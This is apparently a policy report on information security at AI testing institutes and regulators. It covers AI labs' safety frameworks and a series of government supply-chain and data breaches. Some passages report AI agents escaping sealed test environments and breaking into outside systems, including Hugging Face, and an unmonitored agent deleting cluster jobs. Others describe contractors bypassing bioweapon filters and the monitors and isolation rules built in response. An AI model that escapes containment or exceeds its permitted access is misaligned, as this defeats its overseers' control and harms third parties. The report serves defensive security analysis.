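Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared 12 of the companies' safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

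Security against theft falls under "risk treatment", where the median score was 21% and a company combining the best practices would have scored 54%. That category also covers safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe, so a company's score is not a security rating. Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written commitments, which they acknowledge may not match practice. A company with excellent security but a vague policy would score badly. The grades also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

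The study is more useful for judging how far a company can be held to its commitments. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" where a company would otherwise have to do something expensive. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. An overseer that relied on these documents often could not tell whether a company had broken a promise.

### Break-ins and contractors

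The best-known intrusion at a laboratory was in early 2023, when a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker stole details about the design of the company's technology but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. OpenAI told its staff that April. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual and that no customer information had been stolen. The public learned of the break-in more than a year later, when The New York Times reported it.

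Anthropic pays outside firms to supply people who rate and label its models' answers. In 2026, a few of these contractors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, which let them use models they had no permission to use. One was Mythos Preview, a restricted model that was among Anthropic's most capable at the time. They had access to it for about two weeks, without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

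Anthropic learned of this in April from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The route had been open for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

The same platforms had a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use turned off the biological-weapons filters for all of this contractor traffic, along with the logging that would have shown what the filters caught. Around 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms, many with weak screening, had vetted these people, and Anthropic acknowledges that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of these firms. The company later had a model search the stored conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate testing and found no clearly concerning misuse.

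Testing institutes attract thieves mainly because they have access to models without safeguards. In this case, tens of thousands of lightly vetted contractors had a version of that access for 11 months. A spy who wanted to query Claude without safeguards would probably have found it easier to apply for a labelling job than to recruit someone at AISI.

Testing contractors also made security errors that summer. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left internet access open, though Claude had been told it had none. The following week OpenAI disclosed a similar error at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). AISI reported its own incident at about the same time, but it had given the models internet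 access deliberately.

In another case that July, agents at OpenAI, models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Better-configured tests would have prevented the errors at the outside testers, but they would not have been enough here, because the models found a way out of a sealed environment.

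### The changes of August 2026

In its account of Astra's release, OpenAI said it responded by holding back some large training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter requirements for the systems they ran on. It restarted one of the runs on August 28.

Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence in these tests, the correct configuration of the test environment. It paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, built a monitor that blocks a model's escape attempts before they run, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation.

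Other changes had begun in April, when Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. RAND had recommended such restrictions two years earlier.

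The August announcement also contains rules for overseers. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow them:

- **Isolation:** tests run without internet access by default, and testers keep API keys outside the test environment.
- **Checks beforehand:** testers verify the configuration every time. They also ask the model to try to escape, under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved.
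- **Clear limits:** the prompt tells the model which targets and actions are allowed.
- **Live monitoring:** a monitor watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the test if the model breaks the limits.

Almost all of the published rules are meant to contain the model, and only the one on API keys has much to do with preventing theft. The rules do not cover how a tester should store transcripts, vet its staff or protect a developer's documents. An institute could follow every rule and still have working methods for bypassing safeguards stolen by someone who guessed an employee's password.

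Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a deadline of July 2027 for completing most of a list of security improvements. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype, mainly to measure how much isolation would slow its researchers, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not focused on the physical security that such a network would need. Some governments already use classified networks that are ahead in physical security.

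### How much the record leaves out

Nearly everything known about these companies' security comes from the companies themselves. Brundage and colleagues note that much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential, so publishing more would not settle how secure the companies are. They propose four levels of audit, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the upper two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now.

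Outsiders have made a few deeper checks. An employee of METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring early in 2026 and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. Anthropic has also described an internal agent that deleted many computing jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was monitoring the agent, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone, so they might not have noticed a quiet theft from the same cluster.

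Companies also have some freedom not to disclose incidents. A newspaper made the 2023 forum intrusion public. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the theft of weights, or malicious changes to them, as a "critical safety incident". The theft of design notes alone would not meet that part of the definition. Anthropic's long list of failures may therefore reflect greater candour rather than worse security, and a competitor with a short list may have had fewer incidents, noticed fewer or published fewer. Anthropic concluded from the contractor gap that it was more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

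### What this means for the overseers

How much risk an overseer adds depends on which attackers the laboratory can already stop. If an institute held a copy of a model's weights, a foreign intelligence service that could already steal them from the developer would gain only another place to steal them from. But for a criminal gang that the developer can keep out, a badly protected copy at the institute might be the only one within reach. An overseer's most important security task is therefore to stop the criminals and corporate spies that the better laboratories now say they can stop.

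If a developer reached SL4, an institute still protected only against criminals would become the obvious target for a state. Overseers therefore have to improve their security as quickly as the companies do, and Anthropic aims to complete its next round of improvements in less than a year.

The argument also applies only to material the laboratory holds. An institute's own methods for defeating safeguards, and its comparisons of several companies' models, may exist nowhere else. Weak security at a laboratory does not make the theft of that material from the institute less harmful.

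## Breach reports: government agencies entered through their suppliers

Government agencies rely on software and cloud services from private companies. Attackers have repeatedly broken into one of these companies and used its products or credentials to enter the agencies. This is called a supply-chain compromise. Two of these intrusions reached the US Commerce Department, which houses the testing institute CAISI. Investigators have learned much about how the attackers got in, how long they stayed and who noticed them.

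### SolarWinds, 2019 to 2020

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software lets an organisation monitor and manage its computer network. Many federal agencies used Orion, which needs broad access to the networks it manages. The fullest public chronology of the intrusion is in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

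Attackers entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They first put test code into the company's Orion software, presumably to learn whether anyone would notice. In February 2020 they added a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an intruder remote access. SolarWinds unknowingly built the backdoor into its updates, digitally signed them as genuine, and offered them to customers from late March to early June.

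Customers who installed the updates were following standard security advice. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks, so a customer who tested the update on a spare machine for a few days would have seen nothing wrong. The backdoor then collected information about the customer's systems and contacted a server the attackers controlled. The attackers used this information to decide which customers were worth more effort.

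SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the attackers broke into fewer than 100 of them. Nine federal agencies were among the victims. Wales (2021), the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told a Senate committee that his agency called the larger group "exposed" and the smaller "compromised". A testing institute that bought such software would be exposed like any other customer. Whether it became compromised would depend on how much the attackers wanted its files, and results from unreleased AI models would probably interest a foreign intelligence service.

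The attackers used their control of an agency's network to pose as legitimate users of Microsoft's Office 365 cloud service, where they could read email. Wales described the main target as "sensitive but unclassified communications". He also disclosed that the attackers had entered some victims' Office 365 accounts before SolarWinds shipped the backdoor, and that investigators had not found out how.

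FireEye, a private cybersecurity company and one of the victims, discovered the campaign in November 2020. The dwell time, or time between entry and discovery, was about 22 months at SolarWinds and up to about eight months at customers who received the backdoor in an update.

On December 13, CISA (2020) ordered civilian agencies to search their networks and disconnect or power down Orion. Within 72 hours, every agency that had reported using an affected version had taken it offline, according to Wales. But in August 2021 some agencies were still working through the steps required to remove the attackers, and GAO warned that the attackers might still have undetected access.

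### What happened at the Commerce Department

A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed a breach "in one of our bureaus". Reuters identified the bureau as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which works on internet and telecommunications policy, according to Fortune's *Suspected Russian-backed hackers breached U.S. Treasury computers* (2020). Unnamed people quoted in KSL's *Sources*, another version of the Reuters report, said the hackers had monitored the bureau's email for months. NTIA is in the same department as NIST, which contains CAISI.

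The department's chief information security officer, Higgins (2021), gave the Senate a more favourable account. He testified that NTIA had spotted signs of the intrusion itself and that Commerce was one of the first agencies to do so. The department notified CISA and the White House budget office within an hour of classifying the intrusion as a major incident. The FBI and a Microsoft team helped investigate. Commerce also carried out the checks CISA required at the department's other bureaus, but Higgins's written testimony does not include the results, so we cannot tell from it whether the attackers reached NIST.

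NTIA may have missed an earlier warning. In August 2020, someone using an account apparently linked to the bureau uploaded a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malicious software. The file was the first known sample of another backdoor used by the same attackers. The journalist Brian Krebs reported the upload. TechTarget's *Senate hearing raises questions about SolarWinds backdoors* points out that if NTIA staff found the file, they did not recognise what it meant or inform CISA. The Commerce Department did not answer TechTarget's questions about it.

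Higgins's recovery plan included "zero trust", a design in which systems check every request, even one from inside the network. It also included replacing the department's older servers with cloud services. Two years later, attackers got into the department's email through a cloud service.

### Microsoft's stolen key, 2023

When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, Microsoft issues a digital token that proves who they are and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge tokens. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government forged tokens with a stolen key. The key was from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks made it work for organisations' accounts too. The group could open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

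This account comes from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped that year after the process caused a major outage. It also had no system to warn staff that a key was too old. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had obtained the key, but had not confirmed any when the board finished its review.

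The hackers entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts without relying on weak passwords or malicious links. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China shortly before the secretary of state travelled to Beijing.

The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. It paid for a premium Microsoft licence that included a detailed log of who opened which messages, and its security team had written alerts based on that log. One of them, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off in mid-June. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the department investigated and contacted Microsoft on June 16.

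Microsoft informed the Commerce Department a week later. It first said the theft took place on June 21, but later logs showed that access began on June 6, a dwell time of 17 days. Commerce did not have the premium licence, so it had no detailed record of the earlier activity. Microsoft shared only part of its data, and the department could not fully assess the damage, including any effect on bureaus such as NIST.

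None of the British victims had the enhanced logs either, so the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. Microsoft initially thought, wrongly, that the hackers were probably stealing tokens from phones and other devices, so the centre spent two days collecting as many devices as it could.

### Treasury and SharePoint, 2024 and 2025

In December 2024 BeyondTrust, which sells software for repairing computers remotely, told the US Treasury that hackers had stolen a key to one of BeyondTrust's cloud services. The hackers used the key to get past the service's security and into Treasury employees' computers. In a letter to Congress, the Treasury attributed the intrusion to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and said the hackers had obtained unclassified documents. Bloomberg later reported that they had obtained more than 3,000 files.

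CNN reported in January 2025 that the same hackers had breached the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Companies give that office confidential details of planned deals, which makes it the victim in these cases whose work most resembles an AI regulator's.

In July 2025, attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, without needing to break into Microsoft itself. The flaws affected servers that customers ran themselves, and a fix Microsoft had issued earlier that month was incomplete. Eye Security, a Dutch company, found the attacks around July 18, and Microsoft linked some of them to Chinese state groups. The attackers copied secret keys from the servers, which could let them return after the owners had fixed the flaws.

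The US Energy Department confirmed that the SharePoint attack had hit both the department and its National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department said the attack had affected only a very small number of systems and credited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud, which did not have the flaw. The nuclear agency had been testing Anthropic's Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge since 2024, so at least one government body that tests AI models has suffered this kind of intrusion. It ran those tests in a Top Secret environment, which attackers should not have been able to reach from a SharePoint server on the internet.

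### The European Commission, 2026

The Commission, which contains the EU AI Office, had two breaches in the first three months of 2026. On January 30, CERT-EU, the security team for EU institutions, detected an intrusion into the system that manages Commission staff's mobile phones. The Commission said it had cleaned the system within nine hours and that the hackers might have seen some employees' names and mobile numbers, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission hit by cyberattackers targeting mobile management platform* (2026). The Commission found no sign that they had got into the phones themselves. Names and numbers are minor losses, but they would help someone trick or recruit an official.

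The Commission did not identify the product or the attackers. The Stack noted that the discovery came one day after the software company Ivanti warned customers of two critical flaws in its phone-management software. *Rapid detection following intrusion into the European Commission's mobile infrastructure*, from the Spanish government's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also treats those flaws as only a possible route.

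The second breach was larger. It began when a group called TeamPCP tampered with Trivy, a widely used program that scans software for security weaknesses, and the Commission received the altered version through its normal updates. On March 19 the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts, which gave them control of other Commission accounts. They then searched for more passwords and keys. The Commission's security centre noticed the breach on March 24, according to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026).

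CERT-EU inferred that the attackers got in through Trivy because the dates matched, the attackers were after cloud credentials, and the Commission was using the altered version at the time. The stolen data came from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients. Of these, 42 were parts of the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies, according to Security Affairs' *European Commission breach exposed data of 30 EU entities, CERT-EU says*. On March 28, a criminal group called ShinyHunters published 350 gigabytes of the stolen data.

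Much of the stolen email was automated notifications with little content, though some contained messages submitted by the public. Officials said the Commission's internal systems were unaffected (BeyondMachines, 2026). The AI Office would have little reason to keep a company's safety documents on a platform for public websites. It is more worrying that one key opened several accounts, because an attacker could exploit the same weakness in a cloud that held more sensitive material.

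### The cases compared

| Case | Route | Government victims | Known losses | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Backdoor in a software update | Nine US agencies, including Commerce | Unclassified email | FireEye, a private company |
| Microsoft email, 2023 | Forged logins signed with a stolen Microsoft key | State, Commerce and bodies in other countries | About 60,000 emails from State, and an unknown amount elsewhere | The State Department |
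| BeyondTrust, 2024 | Stolen key to a remote-repair service | US Treasury | Unclassified documents | BeyondTrust |
| SharePoint, 2025 | Flaws in document-sharing software | Energy Department and others | Keys to the servers; document losses unclear | Eye Security, a private company |
| Commission phones, 2026 | Unconfirmed, possibly flaws in Ivanti software | European Commission | Possibly staff names and mobile numbers | CERT-EU |
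| Commission cloud, 2026 | Altered security scanner, then a stolen cloud key | The Commission and at least 29 other EU bodies | Tens of thousands of files from hosted websites | The Commission's security centre |

After SolarWinds and a similar attack on another product, Senator Rob Portman complained that private companies, not the government, had discovered both intrusions, TechTarget reported. Wales accepted part of the criticism. He told senators that the government had relied largely on sensors at the edge of its networks and that "you can only secure what you can see", according to CyberScoop. Government teams have done better since then, finding three of the four later intrusions that the victim's own systems could reasonably have detected. The Commission's security centre took days to detect an intrusion, while agencies had taken months in 2020.

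That improvement may be partly an illusion, because the table includes only intrusions that someone has found. An attacker who has been reading an agency's mail undetected since 2024 would not appear in it. For the same reason, the number of breaches an agency reports is a poor measure of how secure it is. The State Department is prominent in the 2023 case because it had paid for good logs and employed people to read them. A less careful agency might have had the same intruders and never found them.

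Reporting rules also affect what outsiders learn. US agencies must notify Congress of a "major incident", but each agency decides whether an intrusion qualifies. Only five of the 24 largest agencies declared one over SolarWinds, according to GAO. None declared one over the flaws in Microsoft's email-server software that attackers exploited in early 2021.

These reports also leave out the attacks that failed. If foreign services succeeded twice in ten serious attempts on the Commerce Department over six years, its defences are much weaker than if they succeeded twice in a thousand. Nobody has published the number of attempts, so case reports cannot show how likely an overseer is to lose something in a given year. They are better evidence of what capable attackers can do. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been the most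 detailed source of such reports. What outsiders know about the Treasury and SharePoint cases comes mainly from official letters, company statements and the press.

### Controls that would have helped

The SolarWinds backdoor was of little use until it could contact the attackers' server. CISA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that a firewall blocking all outgoing connections from the machines running Orion would have neutralised it, although not every agency could work that way. RAND's limits on data leaving the machines that hold model weights apply the same idea. At RAND's example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, the 350 gigabytes from the Commission's cloud breach that ShinyHunters published would have taken about 100 years to copy. Such a limit would be impractical for a public website, but a testing institute could impose it on a store of dangerous transcripts that a few people consult.

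Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the 2023 theft, because the email was already in Microsoft's cloud. The customers' main defence was good logging, which helped the State Department notice that something was wrong. After SolarWinds, six of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA could not produce enough data to work out what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, so evidence from the early months of the intrusion may have been gone before anyone looked. In August 2021 the White House budget office set logging requirements and a four-step scale for measuring progress. Two years later Commerce still lacked the log that the State Department had used to notice the problem.

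Someone also has to read the logs. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail and that smaller ones would find it difficult. A testing institute as small as AISI would have to rely on its parent department's security team or pay someone else to study it.

Advice about updates is harder to give, because quick repairs helped organisations against the SharePoint attacks, while SolarWinds and Trivy harmed organisations that installed the latest version. An institute can partly resolve this by repairing anything that faces the internet as fast as possible, and updating the tools inside a closed test environment only after others have used the new version for some weeks. Even that might not have been enough against SolarWinds, whose tampered updates were available for more than two months without anyone raising the alarm.

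The damage at the Commission would have been smaller if each key had opened only one account and expired within hours, because the attackers would have had to steal many more keys. Replacing old signing keys would have prevented much of the damage in 2023, but only Microsoft could replace them. The board recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a way to re-examine approved services after serious incidents. Until it did, an agency could do little about a careless supplier except switch to another one.

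### Whether a testing institute inherits the exposure

An institute that uses ordinary cloud email is as exposed as any other customer. In 2023, the hackers could have entered an AI tester's Exchange Online mailbox as easily as they entered Raimondo's, however careful the tester was. Testers have to tell developers how they got past a model's safeguards, and they discuss drafts and schedules with colleagues in other agencies. Any of this information that they put in email is only as safe as the email supplier. They can avoid much of the risk by keeping working bypasses and dangerous transcripts out of email, or by encrypting them with keys the supplier does not hold.

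The Trivy attack is probably a closer match to how these institutes work. TeamPCP designed its malware to run inside the automated systems that programmers use to build and test code, and to steal the passwords and keys stored there. AI testers also use automated systems, which need a key to reach a developer's API, and an altered tool in the same environment could steal that key. According to Hartman (2026), the same campaign also involved LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to many AI models. An evaluator comparing several companies' models might install such a tool.

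Model weights would be harder to steal this way, because neither a tester's mailbox nor an API key contains them. These cases are therefore strong evidence that credentials, test results and filings are at risk, but weak evidence that weights are, unless an institute stores them in an ordinary commercial cloud.

### The laboratories' suppliers

AI companies buy from many of the same suppliers, so these breaches don't prove that governments protect information less well than AI companies do. Most of the private organisations that Wales listed as SolarWinds victims were technology companies. TeamPCP's first publicly confirmed victim was Mercor, which recruits experts to help AI companies train their models. Microsoft, whose key was stolen, is a frontier developer with a CAISSI testing agreement. In January 2024 it disclosed that hackers working for another state had reached its corporate email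 and some of its source code.

An overseer adds less risk to documents the laboratory also holds if the two share suppliers. Hackers who can open any mailbox on a shared email service, for example, could read the laboratory's security plan without needing the regulator's copy. If the laboratory and regulator use different services, hackers can get the plan by breaking into either one.

The attackers in these breaches mostly took unclassified material. The Treasury described its stolen documents as unclassified, and there is no public evidence that the SolarWinds attackers reached classified networks. This is a good reason to run the most dangerous tests in classified environments, but doing so would not protect the company documents that regulators read on ordinary office systems. Foreign intelligence services evidently consider such systems worth attacking. In 2023, hackers who could have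 opened almost any mailbox on Microsoft's service chose the Commerce Secretary's unclassified email, among others.

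## Breach reports: regulators and record-keepers that lost other parties' secrets

In the supplier attacks, hackers mostly read the government's own correspondence. Other agencies have lost secrets that belonged to someone else, such as the life histories of security clearance applicants or the security plans of chemical plants. Most of the owners had little choice about handing over the material and no say in how the agency stored it. An AI company that files a security plan with a regulator is in a similar position.

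### Years of warnings at the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the human resources department of the US federal government. Before 2015 it also ran background checks for most agencies' security clearances. Applicants told it about their debts, drug use and mental health treatment, and named people close to them. Hackers copied this information, and OPM disclosed the breach in the summer of 2015.

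OPM's inspector general, a watchdog inside the agency, had been reporting serious security weaknesses since 2007. *Statement of Michael R. Esser* (Esser, 2015) summarised the audits for Congress. The auditors first criticised the lack of security policies, and by 2009 they were also criticising the lack of a central team to enforce such policies. Each office looked after its own systems, often through staff who had no security background and already had another full-time job. OPM later centralised this work, and in 2014 the auditors classed the problem as less serious.

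Other problems were getting worse, including OPM's failure to keep its systems authorised. Before a federal system may operate, an official must formally decide that it meets security standards. In 2014, 11 of OPM's 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation. Two of them hosted more than 65% of all the systems OPM ran itself, and two more belonged to the office in charge of background investigations. The inspector general recommended that OPM's director consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but OPM shut down none. Esser thought authorisations were often delayed because the officials responsible suffered no consequences.

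An authorisation alone wouldn't have kept a hacker out. The auditors also found weaknesses that mattered more directly: OPM had no accurate list of its servers and databases, some of its automated scans for security flaws weren't working, and its main monitoring tool received data from only 80% of major systems.

### Two intruders, one of them unseen

The fullest account of the break-in is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff. The committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016) dates the first known access to July 2012, based on malware that investigators found three years later.

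In March 2014, the government's computer emergency team told OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM watched the intruder for a while to learn what he was after, and during that time he copied documents about the systems that held background investigations. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that some of these documents might have contained account names, machine names and network addresses.

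The committee called this intruder Hacker X1. On May 7 a second one, Hacker X2, logged in with credentials from KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations, and installed a backdoor. According to Krebs on Security (2016), OPM saw X1 put software that records keystrokes onto the computers of several database administrators, and decided that he was getting too close to the clearance files. OPM expelled him on May 27 in an operation it called the "Big Bang", but it did not know about X2, who remained in the network.

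X2 copied the background investigation files in July and August. In July, after the press reported the earlier theft, OPM acknowledged losing material but said it included no personal information. In December the hackers took personnel records that an Interior Department data centre stored for OPM, and around March 26, 2015 they took fingerprints. In April, 11 months after X2 got in, a contractor on OPM's security team noticed suspicious traffic to opmsecurity.org, a website registered under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's alter ego.

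The committee thought the two intrusions were probably connected and possibly coordinated. It did not name a country, but most outside experts blamed hackers working with the Chinese government.

### A password was enough

The White House budget office had told agencies to require an identity card as well as a password on all their systems by October 2011. Three years later, according to Esser, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications did. *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (Nextgov, 2016) cites a seemingly contradictory figure from the House report, that 99% of users needed only a password. The two figures may describe different months, or Esser may have counted office computers while the committee counted people, including contractors who logged in from elsewhere. Either way, X2 needed only a contractor's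 stolen password to get in.

OPM began requiring a second form of identification for remote logins in early 2015. The committee believed that doing so earlier would have cut off the intruder's access. According to IAPP, Homeland Security official Andy Ozment testified that the change blocked further access from January 2015. But the committee dated the fingerprint theft to two months later, which is hard to reconcile with his testimony.

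The committee's first key finding is that the breach was preventable, though its detailed discussion concludes only that better controls could have delayed, reduced or possibly prevented the theft. The committee blamed a "failure of culture and leadership, not technology", in a passage quoted by SecurityWeek. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to endorse the report because he thought it neglected contractors, whose security requirements he considered inadequate. Both criticisms seem fair, since a contractor lost the credentials and OPM required nothing else to log in. An AI regulator that hires outside evaluators would also depend on their security.

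### Why OPM could not undo the loss

The hackers took 4.2 million personnel files, background investigations on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million of them, according to *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training leaflet from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies. OPM first counted 1.1 million sets of fingerprints, then raised the figure in September 2015 (Fortune, 2015).

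Nextgov's *How Much Damage Can OPM Hackers Do With a Million Fingerprints?* (2015) pointed out that fingerprints, unlike passwords, can't be changed. A past bankruptcy or affair is just as permanent. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said "There's no fixing it" and that the OPM files would remain useful to China until the people in them had grown too old to matter.

The stolen files could also expose people who were not in them. The CIA ran its own background checks, so OPM did not hold its officers' records. A foreign intelligence service could compare the files with a list of American diplomats and suspect that anyone without a file was a spy. The Washington Post reported that the CIA withdrew several officers from the Beijing embassy for this reason.

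OPM also could not find out everything it had lost. It began recording traffic in and out of its background investigation system only in March 2014, after it learned about X1. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the United States would probably never know what data the hackers had accessed during a period of about 17 months beginning in July 2012.

The government paid for credit monitoring, first through a $20 million contract for the people in the personnel files. A larger contract for the other victims offered three years of protection, which Congress extended to ten (House Oversight Committee). These services help against fraud, but they can't do much to stop a foreign intelligence officer from using what they already know about someone's debts.

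OPM has since strengthened its login checks, but its recovery is incomplete. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) rated OPM's security programme at Level 2 of 5, which means the agency has written policies but doesn't follow them consistently. Of the 55 systems the auditors examined, 19 did not meet the basic federal requirements for logging.

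### Theft for profit, and theft of security plans

The hackers who breached OPM were probably after intelligence, but those who stole data from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted money. Listed companies file their financial reports through the SEC's EDGAR system, and they can submit a test file first to check that the real one will go through. Some companies put their actual unpublished results in these test files.

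In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls and copied test files from the SEC's servers, according to the complaint summarised by the SEC (2019). He passed them to traders, who traded in the short time before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October and made at least $4.1 million.

The SEC repaired the flaw promptly after discovering it, but told the public only in September 2017. ThinkAdvisor (2017) reported that one of the SEC's commissioners had only recently heard about the intrusion. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EDGAR System's Governance and Incident Handling Processes* (2018) made 14 recommendations. In 2021 a court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko and one of the traders (SEC). The SEC had no use for the secrets it was storing, because the companies could have tested the system with invented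 numbers.

CISA, the cybersecurity agency that helped design the voluntary framework for testing frontier models, has also put other people's secrets at risk. Chemical plants used its online Chemical Security Assessment Tool to submit surveys, vulnerability assessments and site security plans. In January 2024 an intruder installed a web shell, a program that lets an attacker run commands through a website, on an Ivanti device that connected users to the tool.

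CISA noticed the intrusion on January 26, three days after it began, and immediately took the system offline (CISA, 2024). Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the Ivanti device or copied data from the tool, according to Security Affairs. But CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* warned that the intruder might have been able to see the plants' security plans and the personal details of people the plants had submitted for vetting. CISA published its first official notice in June, although its officials had been confirming the breach to journalists since March (TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool*).

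Thieves could steal from an AI overseer for either purpose. The chemical plants' documents are the closest match to AI filings, because both describe how a company protects something dangerous. An AI company's security plan would help an intruder until the company changed its defences, which might take a few weeks for a software setting but years for a building or a type of chip.

Other stolen material would lose its value at different rates. A secret training method is worth less once rivals discover it for themselves, but a working recipe for a pathogen keeps its value permanently, as a stolen fingerprint does. An overseer can have the developer revoke a stolen API key, but it has to prevent the theft of dangerous transcripts, or avoid keeping them, because they can't be revoked.

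Criminals could also copy the EDGAR scheme. Google and Microsoft are listed companies, and a testing institute may learn before investors do that an unreleased model is unusually good or has a flaw that will delay it. A thief could trade on that knowledge within a day. Deleting files at the end of each test would do little to stop someone already reading the testers' messages.

OPM's first loss suggests that documents that seem dull can be useful to hackers. Despite what OPM said at the time, X1 took the names and partial Social Security numbers of some contractors, as Nextgov reported. The technical manuals he took were probably more valuable, because they could have helped an intruder find the clearance files. For a testing institute, the equivalent might be a list of which employees hold credentials for which company's models. Officials would probably classify such a list below a pathogen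 transcript, but a thief could use it to choose whose account to attack.

### Altered leaks

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) decides whether medicines are safe and effective enough for sale in the EU. In December 2020, while reviewing the first COVID-19 vaccines, it disclosed that hackers had broken in. The EMA traced the breach to a single computer application and said the hackers had mainly wanted information on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines. According to *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021), Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the hackers had accessed documents about their vaccines.

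In January some of the documents appeared online, including internal emails from November about how the agency was evaluating the vaccines. The EMA said the hackers had manipulated some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. According to a more precise statement that Nadkar reported for Reuters later that month, the individual emails were authentic, but the hackers had selected and combined messages from different people, taken screenshots from several folders and mailboxes, and added their own titles. The EMA kept working throughout, and the EU had authorised two vaccines by early January.

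Someone could do the same to an AI testing institute. A tester might write to a colleague that a model had given usable instructions for making a pathogen. Six weeks later, after the developer had fixed the problem, the same tester might write that the model was ready for release. A leaker could publish those two messages without the ones in between. Both would be genuine, but the institute would appear to have approved a model it knew was dangerous.

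The institute would have difficulty defending itself. Digitally signing its final reports would expose a forged one, but would not help against real emails released in a misleading order. The best answer would be to publish the missing messages, but those might explain how to get past the model's safeguards. AISI already keeps much of its research private, so outsiders would have little to compare a leak with.

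But EMA needed hundreds of millions of people to trust its judgement enough to accept a vaccine, while a testing institute mainly needs the trust of officials and a few companies, who can ask it what really happened. An altered leak would probably do more damage to a regulator that was about to fine a company or restrict a model, because the company's lawyers and political allies would have a reason to keep publicizing it.

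Hackers could also change records inside an agency without publishing anything. After the OPM breach, a source in the intelligence community asked Krebs whether intruders who could steal clearance files might also have granted clearances to their own agents. Ozment told Congress that the intruders had the kind of access needed to change data. He had no evidence that they did, and said his colleagues considered it unlikely.

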